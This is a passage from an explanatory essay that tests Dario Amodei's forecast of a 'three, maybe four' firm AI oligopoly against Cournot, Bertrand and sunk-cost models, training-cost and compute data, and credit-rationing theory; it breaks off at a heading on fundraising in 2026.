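# Will frontier AI settle into a stable oligopoly of cloud-backed developers?

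## The forecast of a few lasting AI developers

Frontier AI developers, or frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best known. A popular forecast is that three to five such companies will share the market for the most capable models for years to come, each relying on a large cloud company for capital and chips. Economists call such a market an oligopoly, meaning that a few firms supply it and each is large enough that its choices affect the others.

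Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the clearest statement of the forecast. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked him how AI companies would ever make money. Amodei replied that monopolies such as Facebook usually grow out of network effects, where each new user makes the service more useful to the rest, while very high costs of entry, as in AI, lead to a small number of firms. He said that cloud computing, the business of renting out computers in large data centres, has "three, maybe four" players, and he expects the same number in AI.

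The reasoning depends on the difference between fixed and marginal costs. Training a model is a fixed cost. A developer that spends $1 billion on it has spent that much whether a thousand people use the result or a hundred million. The marginal cost of answering one more request, mostly computer time and electricity, is tiny by comparison. A newcomer has to pay the whole fixed cost before it sells anything. Amodei described this as a bet in which somebody must put up $100 billion and also trust an untried team to do everything the established firms have learned to do. If the newcomer succeeds, the added competition lowers every firm's margins, including its own, which reduces the return on the bet.

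Amodei adds that models differ from one another more than cloud services do. Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, even different kinds of programming, so customers do not just buy the cheapest. Amodei therefore expects margins that are "not zero", though not astronomical. Current losses are consistent with this view because, on Amodei's account, each model earns back more than it cost, but the company is already paying for a much bigger successor. The forecast describes a later period, after training budgets have stopped growing so fast, so neither a loss nor a short list of leaders in 2026 would show whether it is right.

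Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the firms that the forecast favours. Anthropic sold shares to the public before the end of the year, and buyers of those shares would like to hear that its margins will hold up. The company also has a legal interest in the forecast, because expecting several survivors puts it in a more comfortable position with competition authorities than expecting to be alone. Amodei told Patel, "All my lawyers never want me to say the word 'monopoly'".

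### The candidates in December 2026

Five American companies could plausibly be among the few lasting developers. *The Warring States Period*, a mid-2026 essay for investors, points out that three of them, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, can pay for repeated attempts at the frontier with money from their other businesses.

- Google (the Gemini models) has Alphabet's earnings behind it and owns both its cloud and a line of AI chips called TPUs, as Pejic (2026) notes in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*.
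- Anthropic (Claude) raised $107 billion from its stock-market listing and a private placement, by Pejic's count, on top of investments from Amazon, Google and Microsoft; it computes on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.
- OpenAI (ChatGPT) lives on private funding, including a $122 billion round to which Amazon pledged $50 billion, most of it conditional, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026); Converge Digest lists its chip suppliers as Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, with a design of its own under way with Broadcom.
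- Meta (Muse) pays from its advertising business and fills its own data centres with chips from Nvidia and other suppliers, plus some of its own design.
- SpaceXAI (Grok) draws on SpaceX's satellite-internet profits, its lenders and the shareholders it gained when it listed in June 2026; it runs on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns.

A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Only Anthropic and OpenAI really fit the description of a developer that relies on a hyperscaler, and both rely on several. Google is a hyperscaler itself. Meta and SpaceX run their own data centres. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, which helped bring its AI segment $7.56 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. SpaceX's connectivity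 business, mostly the Starlink satellite service, earned $2.37 billion in operating income that quarter, which could not by itself fund the company's $19.6 billion of capital spending.

Observers also disagree about which companies belong on the list. Pejic counts three that dominated the frontier until recently (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and writes that the models of Meta and SpaceX "lack clout in the market". *The Warring States Period* counts five "very credible" American players, although it concedes that SpaceX's Grok 4.5 is not a true frontier model. It adds four Chinese companies and Mistral of France to reach ten labs of serious scale worldwide. The number depends a good deal on how far behind the leader a company may fall and still count, so a forecaster could make the forecast look right by moving that cutoff.

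### Where the idea came from

The word "oligopoly" was in use well before Amodei's interview. In June 2023, Smith and Lewin (2023), in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, published the memo that the Paris company Mistral AI had used to win over its first investors. One heading in the *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo* reads "An oligopoly is shaping up". The reasons it gave were that training needed thousands of powerful machines and trillions of words of good text, and that hardly anyone had experience of doing it.

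The memo was a sales pitch. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, so the scarcity of experienced people was a reason to fund them, and one investor told Smith and Lewin that it had been a key reason for backing the team. A dozen people with the right experience could overcome the barrier the memo described. Mistral planned to reserve 1,536 of Nvidia's H100 processors and expected to need a further 200 million in 2024 to train models beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Three years later, Amodei's hypothetical newcomer starts with $100 billion. Mistral still uses the memo's vocabulary, and Built In's *Mistral AI* quotes its promise of "a credible alternative to the emerging AI oligopoly".

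*The Intelligence Consolidation*, written by tmychow around the spring of 2025, uses the memo's phrase to name a popular story and argues against that story. It says an oligopoly can last when each firm has a niche that others find hard to copy. Trading firms have such niches. They protect their methods with long non-compete agreements and lawsuits, and different firms lead in different assets. AI labs have trouble keeping secrets, partly because California does not enforce non-competes, and better performance has come mainly from spending more on computing, which improves a model at nearly everything at once. Niches then disappear, and the cost of keeping up keeps rising.

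tmychow uses chipmaking as an example of what happens next. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make the then-advanced 130-nanometre chips. By 2020 three could make 7-nanometre chips, and tmychow now puts only one, TSMC of Taiwan, at the frontier. This counts against Amodei's version, because it shows that high entry costs can keep reducing the number of firms even after it falls to three or four. Much depends on whether training costs keep rising. Amodei thinks they must level off eventually, because spending on computing cannot outgrow the economy for ever. tmychow's case for consolidation assumes that each further increase in scale keeps paying for itself.

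Events then went in neither direction. *The Warring States Period* revises a forecast its writer made in 2025, that the need for capital would concentrate the returns around OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of incumbents. By mid-2026 the writer admitted to having underestimated how eagerly investors would finance challengers and how quickly the lead could change hands. The essay calls the result a "fluid oligopoly", with few firms and no settled order, and predicts that the fluidity will squeeze margins. This is one investor's reading of a few weeks of product launches, but it distinguishes the number of firms from the security of their positions, which the popular story treats as the same thing.

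### Four scenarios

Maximilian Gahntz's *Who Wins AI?* (2026) makes a similar distinction more systematically, sorting possible futures by how much money it takes to build a competitive model and how interchangeable models become. Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla and an adviser to the Economic Democracy Fund, writes in a personal capacity and wants European governments to stop a few companies from capturing most of the value.

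| | Models become interchangeable | Models stay different |
|---|---|---|
| High capital barriers | Brent Crude AI | Big AI |
| Low capital barriers | Generic AI | Specialized Frontiers |

In Generic AI, the costs of training and running a good model fall sharply, many companies catch up, and models become like generic drugs. Specialized Frontiers also has room for many developers. In that scenario, general-purpose models are largely interchangeable, but some firms hold lasting leads in particular fields because they have data nobody else can get.

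Both scenarios with high capital barriers leave few firms, but they differ in who profits, so an investor could correctly predict the number of survivors and still lose money on their shares. In Big AI, every generation of models needs more computing, proprietary data and capital than the last, and the survivors can collect what Gahntz calls oligopoly profits. Brent Crude AI is named after the benchmark grade of oil. Only very large companies can afford to drill for oil, but the barrels are interchangeable, and in this scenario most of the value goes to the owners of infrastructure. Amit Joshi, a professor at IMD Business School, similarly argues in Fortune (2026) that once models are commodities, competitive advantage moves from the model to the financial strength of the company behind it.

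Amodei's forecast matches the Big AI scenario, but with lower profit margins. Gahntz thinks that the high valuations of frontier developers make sense only in that scenario and that their prospects look "far weaker" in the other three. Amodei's view conflicts with this, because he compares AI to cloud computing, which he describes as "very undifferentiated" but which still makes money. If he is right, interchangeable models would reduce profits but not eliminate them, and the difference between Big AI and Brent Crude AI would be smaller than it appears in the table.

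### What the forecast claims

An oligopoly is stable, in the sense that matters to investors and regulators, if the number of firms, their identity and their profits last for years and new firms rarely enter. The forecast also includes backing by cloud companies, so it combines five claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

1. The number of frontier developers stays small. A dozen companies at the frontier would refute this, and so would a single one.
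2. The same companies stay. If three firms lead in 2026 and three others lead in 2031, the count has held and the forecast has still failed.
3. They earn more than their costs, with research and training included. A high gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, does not settle this, because training comes out of what is left.
4. Each depends on a hyperscaler for capital and chips. Meta and SpaceX already fit badly, and Google fits only because it is one.
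5. Entry is rare. Here it matters who enters. SpaceX and Meta returned to contention in 2026 with money from other industries, which tells us little about the chances of a start-up with none.

Developers could stop depending on hyperscalers without the market becoming any less concentrated, for instance if Anthropic and OpenAI came to own their data centres. But the claims about profit and entry are in tension, because large profits attract newcomers. Both can hold only if something keeps newcomers out, which in Amodei's account is the amount of money they would have to risk.

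The five claims are not about whether a few firms would race less or take more care. Amodei told Patel that the limited number of players makes it possible to start by getting safeguards in place at each of them. But he was sceptical that three or four companies building similar models would keep one another in check, and he did not expect the small number to solve the problem in the long run.

### Forecasts of two firms, one firm and many

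Pejic, who writes books on technology investing, argued in December 2026 that Anthropic's listing had left a race between Anthropic and Google. Pejic reasoned that money buys model quality and that Anthropic can now raise it from the public, while Google has its own chips, cloud and enormous distribution. In Pejic's view, OpenAI would probably have to list at well below its last private valuation target of $1.25 trillion, which would leave it short of cash and weaken its case to investors. The argument is weakest in assuming that private money will run out. A month before Pejic wrote, OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at that valuation, with perhaps $9 billion to follow (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst (not the Patel who interviewed Amodei), has also forecast two firms.

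A downturn could also reduce the number of developers. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The one-firm forecast comes in several versions. *The Warring States Period* describes how the first lab to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research for better AI, could pull ahead and then attract capital and talent. tmychow thinks one firm could win more conventionally, through consumer chatbots, because people pick one product and stay with it, as they did with web search. Lawyers and economists ask whether AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, argues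 that it isn't, and that a little market power might even be welcome because the hope of profit encourages innovation.

Amodei volunteered the most interesting argument for expecting many firms. If AI models learn to produce AI models, the skill that now protects the leaders could spread through the whole economy, and there would be "no moat around anything at all". He thought this was far off, well after AI reaches the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center". Patel was less sure that it would take so long. AI research depends heavily on raw intellectual power, which advanced AI would make abundant, and few technologies today seem to spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms.

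## Economic theory on fixed costs and the number of firms

Amodei cited the "Cournot equilibrium" when he told Patel that a handful of AI firms could keep positive margins. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published the idea in 1838. In his model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price then settles at the level where buyers take all of it. The model leaves out most of what is peculiar to AI, but economists can use it to calculate exactly how many firms can pay a given fixed cost.

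### How many firms fit in a market

Suppose that the price is P = a − bQ. Here Q is the industry's total sales, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is the amount by which each extra unit lowers the price. Every firm pays c per unit and a fixed cost F each year. A firm that sells one more unit gains the margin P − c, but it loses b on each of the q units it was already selling, so it stops expanding when P − c = bq. If n identical firms behave this way, then Q = nq, and combining the equations gives

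P − c = (a − c)/(n + 1) and q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)).

Each firm earns its margin times its quantity, minus the fixed cost:

profit = (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) − F.

The term (a − c)²/b measures the size of the market and equals four times what a monopolist would earn before fixed costs. In an invented example, the market size is $800 billion a year and F is $50 billion. Three firms would then each earn $50 billion before the fixed cost, which just covers it. With a fourth firm, each would earn $32 billion before the fixed cost and lose $18 billion after it, so the fourth stays out. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in billions of dollars.

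| Number of firms | Original market, F = 50 | Market doubled, F = 50 | Market doubled, F = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 350 | 300 |
| 2 | 39 | 128 | 78 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | −18 | 14 | −36 |
| 5 | −28 | −6 | −56 |

The number of firms that can cover their costs depends only on the ratio of market size to fixed cost. There is room for n firms when that ratio is at least (n + 1)², so a market has room for exactly three when the ratio is at least 16 and below 25. Seven firms would need a ratio of 64. If a three-firm market doubles in size, it has room for a fourth firm, but if the fixed cost also doubles, the number stays at three.

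Amodei is right that margins in this model do not fall to zero with three firms. The price exceeds unit cost by a quarter of the gap between a and c, compared with half under monopoly. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), which uses a Cournot benchmark to study how to fund the sharing of gains from automation, finds that most of the change comes between monopoly and a small oligopoly, and much less between ten firms and twenty-five. But the three firms in the example only break even. If F were just above $32 billion, a fourth firm would still lose money by entering, and each of the three would make a profit of almost $18 billion. That is the most they can make unless a newcomer would have higher costs than they do. Amodei's description of a backer who must trust an untried team suggests that it would, but he did not estimate the difference.

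The calculation also treats entry and exit alike. But a firm that has already paid for its plant will stay as long as its sales cover the costs it could avoid by leaving, so an industry can have more firms than would enter if they had yet to build their plants. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found more producers where sunk costs were higher relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. Data centres resemble chemical plants in this respect, but training does so less because a developer must decide whether to pay for it again with each new model.

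### Price wars and capacity

In the model named after Joseph Bertrand, who criticised Cournot in 1883, firms set prices and then serve the resulting demand. If two firms sell identical products, either can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to c. Neither then recovers its fixed cost, so a firm that foresees the price war never enters against an established rival. Tougher price competition therefore leaves fewer firms. With the figures above, the market can support three firms in Cournot's model but only one in Bertrand's.

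Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, showed that the result can depend on timing. In their model, two firms build capacity, see what the other has built, and then set prices. The only equilibrium outcome is Cournot's, because a firm gains nothing by undercutting its rival if it has no capacity to serve the extra customers. This seems to describe AI developers fairly well, since they have to order computing well ahead. Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two.

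Firms keep their margins in this model only if they build the right amount of capacity. If each can serve the entire market, prices collapse as in Bertrand's model. With somewhat less capacity, firms vary their prices at random in equilibrium. A developer that ordered too many chips in a boom could therefore damage its rivals' margins as well as its own. Kreps and Scheinkman thought it "witless to argue in the abstract" about whether Cournot or Bertrand was correct, and they did not claim to describe any real industry.

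### Quality that money can buy

Cournot's formula does not explain why the fixed cost should double when the market does. One explanation is that firms can spend money to improve their products. In a market twice as large, an improvement that wins over one buyer in ten brings in twice as many buyers, so it is worth paying twice as much for. Spending of this kind therefore tends to grow with the market. Economists call it an endogenous sunk cost because the firm chooses how much to spend and cannot recover the money if it leaves the market.

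Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, studied a market in which all buyers agree on which product is better, but richer buyers will pay more for it. They proved that if better quality adds little to the cost of serving each customer, only a limited number of firms can charge more than unit cost. The limit stays the same however large the market and however small the fixed costs. Competition among the surviving products pushes their prices so low that no buyer would switch to an excluded one, even if its maker sold it at cost.

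Shaked and Sutton expected this to happen where firms improve quality mainly through research and development. AI training fits that description, but models that spend more computing time on each answer fit it less well, because improving their quality this way raises the cost of serving each customer.

A limit on the number of firms need not be low. If serving a customer costs nothing, Shaked and Sutton's equations imply that each firm's richest customer has at least twice the income of its poorest, except perhaps at the lowest-quality firm. When the richest buyer in the market has four times the income of the poorest, there is room for at most two firms. When the ratio is a thousand to one, there is room for up to ten. Buyers of AI range from students to banks, so this theorem alone does not imply a limit of "three, maybe four". It also allows any number of firms to sell an identical product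 of lower quality at cost, alongside the few that earn a margin. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, could be that product.

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, first published in 1991, Sutton (2007) turned the idea into a prediction about whole industries. Larger markets can hold many more firms when technology sets the sunk cost, such as the price of an efficient plant. But if firms can keep attracting buyers by spending more, concentration stays above some minimum however large the market grows. Sutton examined twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where advertising was the cost that firms chose to increase.

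For AI, the argument holds only if enough buyers will pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one would do, and if more spending keeps improving quality. Amodei described the returns as logarithmic. A developer with $100 billion of computing that raised the share used for training from 50 to 70 per cent would get a model only 1.4 times as large, and he thought the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

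This is a problem for Amodei's forecast. He expects a period in which developers spend roughly the same on each successive model while the economy grows by perhaps 10 to 20 per cent a year. In the Cournot example, if the market grows by 15 per cent a year and the fixed cost stays at $50 billion, the market can support a fourth firm after a little over three years and a seventh after about ten. The number stays at three only if training costs keep rising roughly in step with the market. Amodei allowed for that by saying that spending might still be going up, but a levelling off in spending does not by itself make a small number of firms stable.

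### Fierce rivalry and the pull towards monopoly

Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI and reported both fierce competition and a tendency towards natural monopoly. The two are consistent if Bertrand's model is roughly right, because price competition then keeps firms from recovering their fixed costs, and firms that cannot recover them eventually leave.

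The leading developers were close rivals by late 2024. On a leaderboard where people judge pairs of answers, OpenAI's best model had a 55 per cent chance of beating Google's and a 58 per cent chance of beating Anthropic's. Korinek and Vipra considered these models close substitutes and cited observers who believed prices barely covered the cost of running them. Amodei, by contrast, called the industry's gross margins "very positive" in February 2026. Competition may have eased between those dates, or the observers may have misjudged costs that only the developers know.

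Rising fixed costs push a market towards monopoly because they reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems roughly tripled each year. If the fixed cost in the Cournot example tripled annually while the market only doubled, two firms would remain after the first year and one after the second. Korinek and Vipra say that the market will grow as well, but they do not know which will grow faster, and their argument predicts a move towards monopoly only if fixed costs do.

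Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where years of losses ended in a shakeout and the survivors collected monopoly profits. AI has similar economies of scale, and it has economies of scope, since the same model can edit a report or check computer code. Users are also slow to switch. Network effects, however, are much weaker, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. Data from users helps to improve models, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider it the main source of quality. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can even favour firms that are behind, if each additional batch of data improves a model less than the last. In a 2026 policy brief, the OECD found that the market for foundation models had been dynamic over the previous three years, but it identified structural risks in other parts of the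 AI supply chain.

### How concentrated industries age

Beraja and Buera (2026) model an industry shakeout in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*. Firms start small, with high unit costs, and each has some chance of discovering how to produce at scale. Those that succeed become large. The others stay for a while, partly in the hope that a rival will leave first, but eventually exit. In one numerical example with Cournot competition, a small firm has about a 2 per cent chance of success each year, success lowers its unit cost by roughly a quarter, and the industry ends up with three firms.

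The shakeout is more sudden when scale gives firms a larger cost advantage. If large firms have half the unit costs of small ones, many firms enter at the start, and the small ones all leave together once enough large firms have emerged. With a smaller advantage, the number of firms can rise shortly before the shakeout, because late entrants wait less time for the rewards. The presence of many new AI companies is therefore poor evidence against later concentration. If the first large firm can cheaply block smaller ones, the industry becomes a monopoly.

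Beraja and Buera compared 155 digital and AI industries in the United States with early carmaking. In the median industry, firms at the 90th percentile of size were about 40 times as large as those at the 10th, compared with 33 times for carmakers when their number peaked. The number of firms in almost all the digital and AI industries had peaked only recently, so Beraja and Buera think that most of any concentration is still to come. Carmaking went through about two decades of heavy entry before its shakeout.

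The data cover firms with venture funding, grouped by number of employees. The top band runs from 251 to 10,000, which is too broad to distinguish a modest software company from a frontier developer. Beraja and Buera also call their model too stylised for a full quantitative exercise. A bigger problem for this question is that a firm in the model has to succeed only once, whereas a frontier developer has to succeed again with every generation of AI models. Beraja and Buera also consider only outcomes in which large firms never leave, so the model assumes that the leaders survive and cannot be evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI will.

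### Amodei's profit arithmetic

Amodei gave Patel two calculations with made-up numbers to explain how developers could earn money. In the first, a developer buys $100 billion of computing a year. It uses half to answer customers' requests, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half for training. Its profit is $50 billion.

The developer commits to the computing in advance, so its profit is its revenue minus $100 billion. If demand is a third below the forecast, the profit disappears and the idle machines go to research. If demand is a third above it, the profit doubles, but only a third of the computing is left for research. This is why Amodei says developers make profits when they underestimate demand and losses when they overestimate it.

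More generally, such a developer makes money when its gross margin is higher than the share of its computing it spends on training. In this example, the gross margin is two-thirds and the training share is one half. Patel objected that Amodei was treating the half as a constant, when a company that believed in rapid progress should forgo the profit and spend more on training. Amodei cited the diminishing returns described above and added that no company can put everything into training, because without revenue it cannot raise money or buy next year's computing.

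That last point explains why the training share must stay below 100 per cent, but not why it would stop below two-thirds, where the profit runs out. If every developer has to match its rivals' training budgets to keep its customers, the budgets could rise until no profit is left, which is the danger with endogenous sunk costs. Whether developers stay profitable therefore depends on how quickly the returns to training diminish, and Amodei's numbers are based on the assumption that they diminish quickly enough.

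Three developers with these accounts would each earn $100 billion before training costs and $50 billion after them, as in the third column of the table. A fourth firm could enter at a profit, which would cut each firm's earnings after training costs to $14 billion. The simplest Cournot model thus gives the same number of firms as Amodei does, but three firms could keep earning $50 billion each only if something besides the cost of training kept the fourth out.

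His second calculation shows how a company can lose money even when each of its models is profitable. A model costs $1 billion to train. The following year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. That same year, the company spends $10 billion training its successor and reports a loss of $7 billion. The company would have made a profit that year if the successor had cost less than $3 billion.

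The arithmetic is sound, but the $10 billion model would need $40 billion of revenue to earn the same proportional return as its predecessor. If it brought in $10 billion at the same gross margin, it would lose $2.5 billion, more than its predecessor's profit. As long as each model costs several times as much as the one before, the success of earlier models is weak evidence that the next one will be profitable.

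### Whether margins need a permanent lead

Patel's main objection was that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternatives to its model are. He said a company that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. That would mean developers could make money only if progress never stopped. Patel therefore thought profits would vanish in the calm period in which Amodei expects them to be steady.

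Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer when the best model does it and $8 when a rival model does it, and the rival charges $1. The customer will pay at most $3 for the best model. Once the rival catches up, the customer will pay only $1. The rival could be an open-weight model, which a cloud company can offer without paying to train it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) extends this reasoning to argue that the lasting value lies outside the foundation models, however much capital a developer has.

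Amodei did not accept that profits require endless progress. He pointed again to the cost of entry and the differences between models, but these two arguments are hard to combine. If customers disagree about which model is best, a developer can charge those who prefer its model more, even when nobody is making progress. But Shaked and Sutton's limit then no longer applies, and newcomers can offer models that fall between the existing ones until fixed costs make further entry unprofitable. If customers agree, the limit applies and the number of firms stays small, but Patel is right that a developer's margin depends on its lead. Amodei needs models to be different enough to protect margins and too expensive for newcomers to imitate. If tmychow is right that more computing improves a model at nearly everything, such differences may not last.

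Patel's objection also has a gap, because it holds only if the alternative AI model is available. In Kreps and Scheinkman's model, two firms with identical products still earn a margin as long as neither has the capacity to take the other's customers. A developer with no lead could therefore make money while computing is scarce. That protection seems less likely to last into Amodei's calm period, when computing suppliers would have had time to catch up with demand.

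### AI that improves AI

All of these models treat the cost of making a good product as changing slowly. AI that does AI research could change it quickly, and economists can describe the effect in two opposite ways.

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which the developer with the best internal models makes faster progress on the next ones. They say this could let the leader pull further and further ahead, provided that progress does not become harder too quickly. One way to make this condition precise is to suppose that a developer's capability A grows at a rate kAᵐ, where k is the same for everyone. The ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's then keeps growing if m is above 1, stays constant if m equals 1, and gradually shrinks toward 1 if m is below 1. A leader whose own AI speeds up its work therefore pulls further ahead in relative terms only if m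 is above 1.

If the lead does compound, a finite lead is enough to end the oligopoly. In a Cournot market with two firms, the follower sells nothing once its unit cost reaches the price the leader would charge as a monopolist, which is halfway between the leader's unit cost and a. A follower with a large fixed cost would leave the market sooner.

Amodei himself raised the opposite effect, in which the skill of making models spreads to everyone. Beraja and Buera allow for a mild version, in which firms innovate more easily after others have. When Patel suggested that AI research already spreads unusually fast, Amodei replied that it involves more than programming and that some parts are not moving quickly.

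Even if know-how were free, new firms would still have to pay for chips. Suppose that $10 billion of the $50 billion fixed cost in the Cournot example pays for expertise and the rest for computing. If the expertise became free, the market would still hold only three firms. If better methods also let a newcomer match the frontier for a quarter of the original cost, the market could hold seven. But the established firms could use the same methods and spend their full budgets on building something better. Spreading know-how would therefore bring in many firms only if most buyers stopped paying for the extra quality.

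### What needs measuring

In the Cournot model, "three, maybe four" firms requires a ratio of market size to fixed cost between 16 and 36. Amodei told Patel that the industry's compute was growing about threefold a year and that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year. When market size and fixed cost change that fast, their ratio can leave this range within a year or two, and the theory gives no reason for it to return unless spending on quality changes with market size. Data on training costs and revenue are needed to see whether it does.

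To decide between Amodei and Patel, it would help to know how much more buyers will pay for the best model than for the second best, how long a rival takes to catch up, and how much computing capacity sits idle. Idle capacity matters because developers with many spare machines are closer to Bertrand's model than to Cournot's. Theory helps least in predicting whether the same companies will last, because the firms in the Cournot formula are identical and replacing Anthropic with Meta would not change the result.

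## Spending data on training costs and access to capital

In the Cournot model, a market stays at three or four firms only if the fixed cost grows about as fast as the market. Press reports usually treat the cost of training one model as that fixed cost. A developer's yearly computing bill is many times larger and has been growing faster.

### The price of one training run

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the money and hardware behind AI, estimated in 2024 that the cost of a frontier model's final training run, which produces the released model, had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The estimate covers energy and the share of the chips' value used up during the run, so it is much lower than the price of the chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, puts the cost of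 a cluster of 100,000 processors at $3 billion to $5 billion.

Growth may have slowed since. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses cost estimates from the same organisation up to July 2026 to show that the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. At that rate, costs about doubled each year. If they had grown 2.4 times a year, they would have risen eighteenfold. Missing data could explain the difference, because developers reveal little about their newest models.

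*Sovereign by necessity?* cites estimates that training a 2026 model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes about $1.5 billion. Both figures are well below the $5 billion to $10 billion projected for 2026 in older forecasts cited by *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that Anthropic pre-trained its Mythos model on less than 200 megawatts of computing for about two months. By his figures, a megawatt costs $10 million to $15 million a year, so the pre-training cost at most about $500 million.

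### A developer's yearly bill

AI developers spend most of their research computing budgets not on the final training runs of released models but on other work, such as small-scale experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' research computing bills with the estimated cost of training their released models. They based their estimates on the number of calculations each model needed, the speed at which the chips probably ran and the likely price of renting them. Final runs took about 10 per cent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The shares were 23 per cent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12 per cent of $216 million at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. All three estimates have wide margins of error, but none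 is close to half.

Developers also need computing to answer customers' requests. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total costs in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research computing and $2.7 billion for serving customers. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's computing bill has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026. At that rate, a start-up that raised $500 million for one excellent training run could pay for less than four days of OpenAI's computing.

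Only part of these bills belongs in the Cournot formula as a fixed cost, because the computing that serves customers grows with sales. Revenue has also kept pace with these bills so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Its computing bill also grew about threefold. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and passed $47 billion by May 2026, well ahead of its costs. The drift towards monopoly that Korinek and Vipra describe requires fixed costs to grow faster than the market, which had not happened at these two companies by the middle of 2026.

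Two companies also did not hold most of the computing power. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much five developers used in December 2025, in millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. The last column compares these estimates with the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses as its figure for the number in operation worldwide.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of world total |
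|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

OpenAI had less than three times as much as SpaceXAI, and each of the five had enough for several frontier training runs. The world total is uncertain and could be as low as 12 million, in which case the five used about half of it.

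### Why a lender might refuse at any price

High costs do not keep rivals out if anyone with a good plan can raise the money. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on some form of capital rationing, in which investors fund only some firms and the rest cannot raise money even by offering better terms.

In 1981, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss explained why lenders might not raise interest rates enough for the supply of loans to meet demand. When a borrower's project fails, the lender loses much of its money, but when the project is very successful, the lender gets only the agreed interest. Lenders therefore care how the interest rate affects who applies.

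Suppose each borrower needs $100. Half have a safe project that turns it into $120. The other half have a gamble that pays $135 three times out of four and otherwise nothing. The lender can't tell them apart. At 20 per cent interest everyone applies, and the lender gets back $120 from each safe borrower and an average of $90 from each gambler, or $105 per loan overall. At 21 per cent the safe borrowers drop out, and the average repayment from the remaining gamblers is $90.75. Even at 35 per cent, the most a gambler would pay, the lender gets back only $101.25 on average. It does best to stay at 20 per cent, and if it doesn't have enough money for everyone at that rate, it turns some applicants away even though they would pay more.

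Stiglitz and Weiss added that a higher interest rate can lead the same company to choose a riskier project, since the lender bears much of the loss if the project fails.

A frontier start-up resembles the gambler in the theory of credit rationing. If it offered to pay 30 per cent interest on a loan to train a model, a lender might reasonably conclude that it expected either a spectacular success or nothing. The theory applies to debt, but shareholders, unlike lenders, share in a spectacular success, which is one reason young AI companies have mostly sold shares. Credit rationing matters more as the industry borrows more, and Dylan Patel's firm expects debt to fund about $5 trillion of $11 trillion in capital spending between 2024 and 2029.

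### Who could raise money in 2026

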